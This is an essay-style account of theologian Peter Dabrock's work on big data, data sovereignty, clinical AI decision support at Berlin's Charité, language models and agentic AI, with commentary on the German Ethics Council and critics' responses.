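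The members also saw a more hopeful possibility that analysing every area of life might show that nearly everyone has a mixture of good and bad risks. Few people could then think of themselves as simply the healthy ones who pay for the rest. That may help public feeling, but an insurer could still calculate an expected cost from a mixed profile as easily as from any other.

### Objections from both sides

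According to the Deutscher Ethikrat, one council member wrote a dissenting vote that called on researchers and everyone else to do without big data unless comprehensive data protection, effective anonymisation and a right to be forgotten could be guaranteed. The majority hoped to improve protection while the research went on. Since the majority also admitted that anonymisation was becoming less reliable, the dissenter had a fair point about putting safeguards first, though patients who might benefit from the research would suffer from the delay.

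On the day of publication, Bitkom (2017), the association of Germany's digital companies, welcomed the council's recognition of big data's potential. Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, said that doctors had always depended on information.

BIOSKOP, a magazine critical of the life sciences industry, objected that the recommendations called purpose limitation into question and tended to serve medical research. Its *Bedenkliche Empfehlung* (2019) described data donation as a kind of blank cheque. The comparison fits the breadth of the permission, but the council also wanted donors to understand the consequences beforehand and be able to withdraw, which is more protection than someone who has signed a blank cheque usually has.

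The civil rights group Grundrechtekomitee made a more basic objection in *Deutscher Ethikrat contra NAKO-Gesundheitsstudie*, pointing out that the council never questioned research focused on risk factors. Someone who thinks that bad housing and night shifts make people ill may well doubt that recording 200,000 pulse curves is the best way to study the causes of illness. Yet critics also found the council's opinion useful. In *Informierte Einwilligung* (2019), the magazine BIOSKOP complained that Germany's largest biobank was ignoring the council's proposals on self-determination.

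### Who owns the data?

Dabrock wrote a series of further papers on the subject, mostly with Patrik Hummel and Matthias Braun. Augsberg, a lawyer, joined them for an article on sovereignty and data sharing in 2018 and a short German book in 2021. In a 2019 chapter, "Data Donations as Exercises of Sovereignty", Hummel, Braun and Dabrock treated donating data as a way to exercise control over it. Dabrock also gave a keynote on data sovereignty at a conference on AI and ethics in New York in February 2020.

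In 2017 the German Ethics Council rejected the common view that people own their data, even though it described personal data as merely lent to those who collect them. Legal ownership means a fixed, permanent relation to a thing and the power to keep everyone else away from it. That suits a bicycle, but not a genome that a person partly shares with her brother, or messages that two people wrote to each other. The council recommended that a commission of experts examine the legal questions.

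In "Own Data?" (2020), Hummel, Braun and Dabrock asked what people want when they demand ownership of data. They found very different demands and proposed to understand them as claims to redistribution and recognition, a pair of concepts from the philosopher Nancy Fraser that Dabrock had applied to threats to social cohesion the year before. Redistribution is about who profits from the data, while recognition is about whether the people behind it count as having a say. The distinction helps explain why a market in data would disappoint many who ask for one. If the runner sold her pulse data for five euros a month, she would get a little of the profit but might have no more say over what happened to the data.

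For "Data sovereignty: A review" (2021), Dabrock, Max Tretter and two colleagues reviewed 341 publications to see how people use the term. They found that it covers claims by individuals, companies, indigenous peoples and states, often without a clear definition, and that these claims all involve some form of meaningful control over data.

A country can gain digital sovereignty without its citizens gaining control over their own data. A government that speaks of digital sovereignty usually wants data centres, chips and cloud services under its own jurisdiction. It could get all of them without giving the runner any more control. Her pulse data would sit on a server in Frankfurt instead of Oregon, and she still couldn't find out who looked at them. An authoritarian state might even keep data at home so that its police can read them. The council's call for public infrastructure serves both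 national and personal sovereignty, because a patient's rights are easier to enforce against a provider under European law. But the word has so many uses that people can easily agree with it, and it is hard to hold a minister or a company to it.

### Machines that act

The council had also asked in 2017 whether machine learning might produce systems with the authority to make their own decisions, for example about a patient's therapy. That year Dabrock wrote two articles on self-driving cars, which already made decisions in traffic.

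Public debate about these cars was largely about a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the car version, the brakes fail and the software must choose whether to hit, say, a child or two pensioners. Dabrock argued in the *Zeitschrift für Evangelische Ethik*, a journal of Protestant ethics he co-edits, that the real ethical challenges lie beyond such cases. In *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2017, he objected that dilemma scenarios undermine acceptance of the technology before anyone has properly tried it.

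There are good reasons to agree with this. Such dilemmas are rare, a car's sensors may not detect who is a pensioner, and braking is nearly always the best thing to do. Meanwhile, someone has to decide who is liable for a crash, and whether a passenger absorbed in a film can take back the wheel within seconds. A self-driving car also records where its passengers go, which raises the same questions as the runner's wristband. And it could let a man of eighty-five who has given up his licence visit his friends without asking for a lift, which matters a good deal under enabling justice.

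Still, the trolley problem does not go away entirely. Engineers must decide how much room a car leaves a cyclist when there is a lorry on the other side, and every extra centimetre moves a little risk from one person to another. Over billions of kilometres, that affects who dies, even if no single moment looks like a dilemma. Dabrock had to deal with a real dilemma three years later, when the council wrote about ventilators.

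In June 2017 the council devoted its annual conference to autonomous systems and how intelligent machines change people. In March 2020, in the last weeks of Dabrock's chairmanship, it published an opinion on robots in care. The members thought robots could help with lifting, monitoring and even companionship, but only as a supplement to human care. They opposed using them against the wishes of residents or nurses, to replace human relationships, or merely to make care more efficient.

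Within days, care homes were closing to visitors because of the coronavirus, and many residents had little human contact. That October, Dabrock called in *Der Spiegel* for a right to visits and touch. A video call can replace part of a visit, but it leaves out a great deal for someone who, like Dabrock, holds that people meet through the living body.

The German Ethics Council published its first opinion on artificial intelligence as such, *Humans and Machines*, on 20 March 2023. Dabrock had left the council almost three years earlier and did not vote on the opinion.

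## What has he researched, advised on and argued about AI?

Most of Dabrock's research on AI concerns hospitals. FAU lists three such projects under his chair: one on AI-driven decisions in the clinic, one on breast cancer and one on data sovereignty. Many of the resulting papers have ten or more authors, including doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, so their findings are joint work to which he contributes as the ethicist, or one of several.

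### Who decides when software advises

A clinical decision support system gives doctors a prediction or a recommendation about a patient. Older systems followed rules that experts wrote. Newer ones find patterns in the records of thousands of earlier patients, and often nobody can say exactly why the software flagged one person and not another.

*A Primer on an Ethics of AI based decision support systems in the clinic* (2020), which Dabrock wrote with Matthias Braun, Patrik Hummel and the criminal lawyer Susanne Beck, examines how such systems affect the people in a hospital. It sorts the systems by how much they leave to the doctor. With a conventional system, she reads a recommendation and decides. An integrative system deals with the patient more directly, so she joins an exchange already under way. A fully automated system would act without her.

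The further a hospital moves along this scale, the harder it is to say whom a patient is trusting and who has to answer for a mistake. A doctor who followed a wrong recommendation can point to the approved software, and its manufacturer can reply that the software only advised. The four authors looked for a solution in "meaningful human control", a concept from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had set two conditions for it in 2018. The system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and somebody has to understand it well enough to take responsibility for what it does. Dabrock, Beck and two colleagues returned to the concept in 2024 and applied it to decisions that doctors and patients make together, in a handbook that both philosophers helped to edit.

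This standard is hard to meet in a busy clinic. A doctor who confirms thirty predictions in a morning is formally in control, but she may not have had time to disagree with any of them.

### A kidney clinic in Berlin

Dabrock's group could study these questions on a real system at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. Doctors there look after people with transplanted kidneys, many of which eventually fail. An early warning of failure gives them time to adjust the drugs against rejection, prepare for dialysis or look for another donor.

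Roland Roller and colleagues, including Dabrock, described the software in *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system* (2022). They had built it from the routine records of 1,516 patients and measured it by a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for always ranking patients who develop the predicted complication above those who don't. On past data, it scored 0.95 for transplant failure and 0.83 for rejection. Doctors then judged cases with and without its help. Their estimates moved towards the software's but became no more accurate, scoring about 0.8 for failure and a little over 0.6 for rejection either way. The software and the doctors also flagged partly different patients, which is the best argument for using both.

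In a companion study whose title quotes one of the doctors, "Nothing works without the doctor" (2022), David Samhammer, Dabrock and others interviewed experienced kidney specialists who had tried the system. The specialists wanted explanations and control, and they wanted to keep the traditional strengths of their profession. The interviewers concluded that what makes an explanation useful depends on the situation. For example, a specialist deciding whether to order a biopsy probably needs to know which blood values led to the warning, while her patient may only want to know whether to start looking for a donor.

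Hummel, Dabrock and colleagues later used interviews and group discussions to compare the views of patients and clinicians. Both groups expected hospitals to use data for purposes that patients would endorse, and to produce some benefit for society. Both still held individuals responsible for a treatment's outcome. The researchers suspected that more capable software would unsettle this intuition, and wanted institutions to take on part of the responsibility. They have a point, because a doctor who takes all the blame has a motive to ignore any warning she can't explain, or to follow every warning to protect herself.

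The next project, PRIMA-AI, was about shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. Its 2024 protocols described a planned randomised trial and repeated interviews with patients, their doctors and the relatives or friends who support them. Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues published the trial in May 2026 as *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*. Dabrock is the eleventh of its fourteen authors, who include kidney specialists from the Charité and researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The risk prediction was built into the electronic health record, which doctors already used.

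Few AI systems in this field reach such a trial. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a review from the same year, warns that accurate predictions are not evidence that AI improves decisions about transplants or makes the organs last longer. The doctors in Berlin whose accuracy stayed the same illustrate this. Only studies that intervene in care can show such benefits. Even a trial can't settle everything, since a patient who learns that her kidney will probably fail within a year may plan better but also lose sleep. In 2026 the group also published a paper on distress among patients whose transplants were working poorly.

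### The transparent patient

Dabrock's own concerns are easier to recognise in the papers he wrote with one or two theologians from his chair. Under most AI guidelines, technology should be transparent. In *Transparent human – (non-) transparent technology?* (2022), Tabea Ott and Dabrock pointed out that the patient has to become transparent first, because the software can only help people whose data it has. They denied that transparency is an ethical principle in its own right. A hospital could explain its algorithm perfectly and still treat a patient badly. The patient also needs others to recognise her as a person, and Ott and Dabrock borrowed the philosopher Judith Butler's term "intelligibility" for this.

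In 2023, Dabrock, Max Tretter and other colleagues also warned about using AI to make doctors more certain. They argued that a system that produces clear answers may reduce patients to what it can measure, and that a clear answer leaves doctor and patient less to discuss.

Radar sensors can monitor a dying patient's breathing and heartbeat without touching her or attaching electrodes to her skin, which spares her some discomfort. But they can't register fear, family or faith, which palliative care also attends to. Ott, Dabrock and five colleagues argued that sensors could marginalize these concerns, and asked for evidence that a sensor serves a purpose before anyone installs it. This applies Dabrock's older thinking about the living body to a new device. It would be a weak argument against the device itself, because a nurse who no longer has to wake a patient to take her pulse could spend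 that time talking to her when she is awake.

### Among the engineers

The German National Academy of Science and Engineering (acatech) advises the government on technology. In 2017 it made Dabrock its first full member from theology, according to FAU, and in 2022 it elected him to its executive board.

In September 2018 the software company SAP announced an external panel on the ethics of AI, with Dabrock as one of its five members. Another was Henning Kagermann, who had led both SAP and acatech. SAP presented the panel as the first of its kind at a European technology company. Such panels soon gained a bad reputation. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, accused industry of "ethics washing", or cultivating debates about ethics to put off regulation. He was not writing about SAP, but the same suspicion applies to any panel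 that a company appoints and can ignore.

Dabrock also belongs to the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts that the federal research ministry founded in 2017 at acatech's suggestion. He gave the closing speech at one of its conferences in 2021 and asked in the title whether ethics held AI back or was a condition of its success.

That year the network was discussing "criticality", the idea that the rules for an AI system should depend on how much harm it could do. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of criticality in 2019, and the European Commission based its April 2021 draft AI law on classes of risk. The network's paper, which FAU lists among Dabrock's works, describes criticality as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness. In a separate contribution, Dabrock wrote about the difficulty of putting the concept into practice.

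The kidney software can do little damage as a reminder to a specialist who knows the patient. But if a hospital used the same score to decide who gets an appointment this month, someone could lose a kidney because of a wrong number. The program is identical in both cases, so a regulator who assigns it a level has to guess how people will use it. The council made a similar objection in 2017 to sorting data into sensitive and harmless kinds. Still, lawmakers need categories, because an authority can't examine every use in every hospital, and a rough classification is likely to protect more people than a perfect one that nobody can apply.

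### "Test everything"

In 2022 Dabrock published a fifteen-page essay on AI in the *Theologische Literaturzeitung*, a theological review journal. Its title, "But test everything, and keep what is good!", comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Paul was telling the congregation not to despise members who claimed to speak for God as prophets, but not to believe them all either. As a motto for AI, the verse is a warning against both condemning a technology before trying it and calling it good because it works.

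The following year he and the theologian Florian Höhne wrote an article in *Zeitzeichen* about what AI means for religion, titled "Noch lange nicht fertig" ("Nowhere near finished"). The subject was in the news. In June 2023, during the Protestant church congress in nearby Nuremberg, more than 300 people had attended a service at a church in Fürth that ChatGPT had largely written and that avatars on a screen delivered.

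Lutherans have a reason to take such a service seriously. The Augsburg Confession of 1530, their founding statement of belief, holds that God's word is effective even when a wicked person preaches it. That might mean it doesn't matter much whether there is a preacher. But if faith is an answer to a claim, as Dabrock argued in his thesis, a sermon should come from someone who has heard the claim and can be asked about the answer. A language model assembles its text from what other people have written, and no one in the pulpit can answer for it. On these premises a pastor could use the software to draft a sermon or find a psalm, but she would have to make the words her own before speaking them. A hospital visit would be harder to hand over to software, because the visitor's presence is most of the point.

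### ChatGPT and the call for a pause

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Dabrock set out his view of language models in *Why a responsible design of language models is needed*, a statement for the Plattform Lernende Systeme. He expected the models to pass the usual forms of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. He began with bias, which he thought developers should minimise but could never remove, since biases also express attitudes to life. He did not want to remove every bias, and judged each by whether it was compatible with human dignity and human rights.

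He was more worried about writing. The modern idea of an individual with an inner life developed partly through people writing letters, and he thought that a complex society still needs people who form themselves through writing. He would not miss the survey essays that first-year students hand in, but pupils would have to learn to write for themselves in some other way.

He also feared a new inequality in which better-off readers would go on enjoying texts by human authors while people with less money and education made do with "literary crumbs" from ChatGPT. That may underrate how much ChatGPT can help the second group. A girl whose parents can't help with her homework gains more from a chatbot than a girl with a private tutor does, and by the standard of enabling justice this should count heavily. Dabrock would hardly deny it, since he opposed demonising the models or banning them in general.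 He wrote that people are also responsible for what they fail to do, so society should shape the technology and take everyone along. He named education as the place to start but didn't say what schools should change.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, described an out-of-control race to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. That April, Jungkunz, a journalist at the *Nürnberger Nachrichten*, asked Dabrock and the computer scientist Ute Schmid about the letter. Dabrock said he didn't think such worldly people were naive enough to expect programmers to close their laptops for six months. He read the letter as a signal to politicians,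 scientists, schools and companies to form alliances early, while they could still shape the technology. Schmid had signed the letter, although she didn't believe in the pause either.

The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, including changes to the human germline. Dabrock knew that case well, because four years earlier he had presented the council's call for a moratorium on it. There are good reasons to treat germline editing and AI differently. Germline editing needs an embryo, a clinic and a doctor who can lose her licence, and few companies were making money from it. Even so, He Jiankui had gone ahead, and few people concluded from this that a moratorium was pointless. In 2019 Dabrock had also said that a bare call for a moratorium would be moralising, so looking for the political message behind the letter was at least consistent with his earlier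 view.

He did not take up its central fear. The dangers he described to Jungkunz were a malicious flood of fake texts, pictures and videos that are hard to check, a widening gap between people who pay for good journalism and people who don't, and the "disappearance of the author" who can be held to account for a text. All of these come from people using AI badly or relying on it too much. When he spoke of keeping the power to shape AI, he meant that institutions must keep pace with the industry, not that systems might escape human control. He held these views in the spring of 2023, when the public knew AI mainly as a program that answers questions.

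### Five past twelve

In 2025 Dabrock published a short analysis in the Bavarian town of Tutzing titled "Fünf nach zwölf" ("five past twelve"), with the subtitle "'Embracing Hopelessness' in digital neocolonialism". The title plays on the German expression "five to twelve", which means that there is barely time left to prevent a disaster.

The English words almost certainly refer to a 2017 book of that name by the theologian Miguel De La Torre. He argues that hope often comforts the privileged, who can wait for things to improve and so leave them as they are. People without prospects have to act anyway, and giving up hope can free them to do it. He sees hopelessness as a reason to resist rather than to resign oneself.

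"Digital neocolonialism" usually means that a few rich companies take data and cheap labour from poorer countries and sell them the finished product. Kenyan workers, for example, earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could train its software to filter them out. Europeans have begun to use similar language about their own dependence on American technology. The comparison with colonialism fits the Kenyan workers fairly well, but it fits a German ministry that rents American cloud services much less well, because the ministry signed a contract and could switch to another provider at some expense.

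Dabrock's tone has changed considerably. In 2018 he was already attacking the platforms' surveillance, but he asked what could be done before dignity suffered. In 2020 he was still recommending trust and data sovereignty to companies as a guide to digital responsibility. He called himself "not optimistic, but hopeful" in the title of a 2021 article, and titled another in 2022 "Hope despite the mess!" In 2023 he was troubled by inequality between readers in the same country. By 2025 he was writing about domination and a deadline that had passed.

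### Agents and networks

Dabrock remained calmer in his academic papers. In *Ethical perspectives on AI Agents and Agentic AI*, Hahn, Tretter and Dabrock (2026) discuss systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Instead of just suggesting a specialist, as a chatbot might, an agent can choose one, send her the patient's records and book the appointment. The three theologians emphasise that such systems have broad agency, which affects human autonomy more than earlier AI did and entangles people more deeply with technology.

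The "data agent" that the council recommended in 2017 was software meant to carry out wishes its owner had already stated. A current agent, by contrast, can work out what its owner probably wants and act on it, and she may only find out afterwards. This saves her a good deal of trouble, but each time she accepts the result, she has a little less reason to form a wish of her own. Loss of control is not among the three points, although broad agency would make it possible.

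Hahn and colleagues use wide reflective equilibrium. One starts with firm judgements about particular cases, compares them with general principles and with background theories about people and society, and revises whatever fits worst until everything fits together. The method works best when people already have firm judgements, but agents are so new that few people have any about them. This may be why the three offer their analysis as a starting point and urge researchers in other disciplines to contribute.

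Also in 2026, Dabrock and three co-authors proposed a framework for governing medical AI that draws on actor-network theory, which the sociologist Bruno Latour helped to found. The theory treats objects as participants in what people do. Latour's best-known example is the speed bump, which makes drivers slow down whether or not they care about the children in the street. On this view, the kidney software is one part of a network that also includes the colour of the warning on the screen, the length of a consultation and the insurer's payment rules. A regulator who inspects only the algorithm will miss much of what determines how a patient fares.

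The theory fits Dabrock's interest in relationships, but it is an odd choice for a theologian of human dignity. Latour deliberately described people and things in the same terms, and critics have long objected that this makes it hard to hold anybody responsible. The theory describes networks but gives no way to judge which are good, so the norms in a "normative framework" have to come from elsewhere.

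The same year, acatech published a paper by Dabrock and six co-authors on people and society in the digital transformation. Its subtitle includes the words "design principles and fields of application". Design principles are of little use to anyone who thinks it is too late to design anything. But a paper for an engineering academy will sound different from a single-author essay, and De La Torre's kind of hopelessness allows practical work without much confidence that it will succeed.
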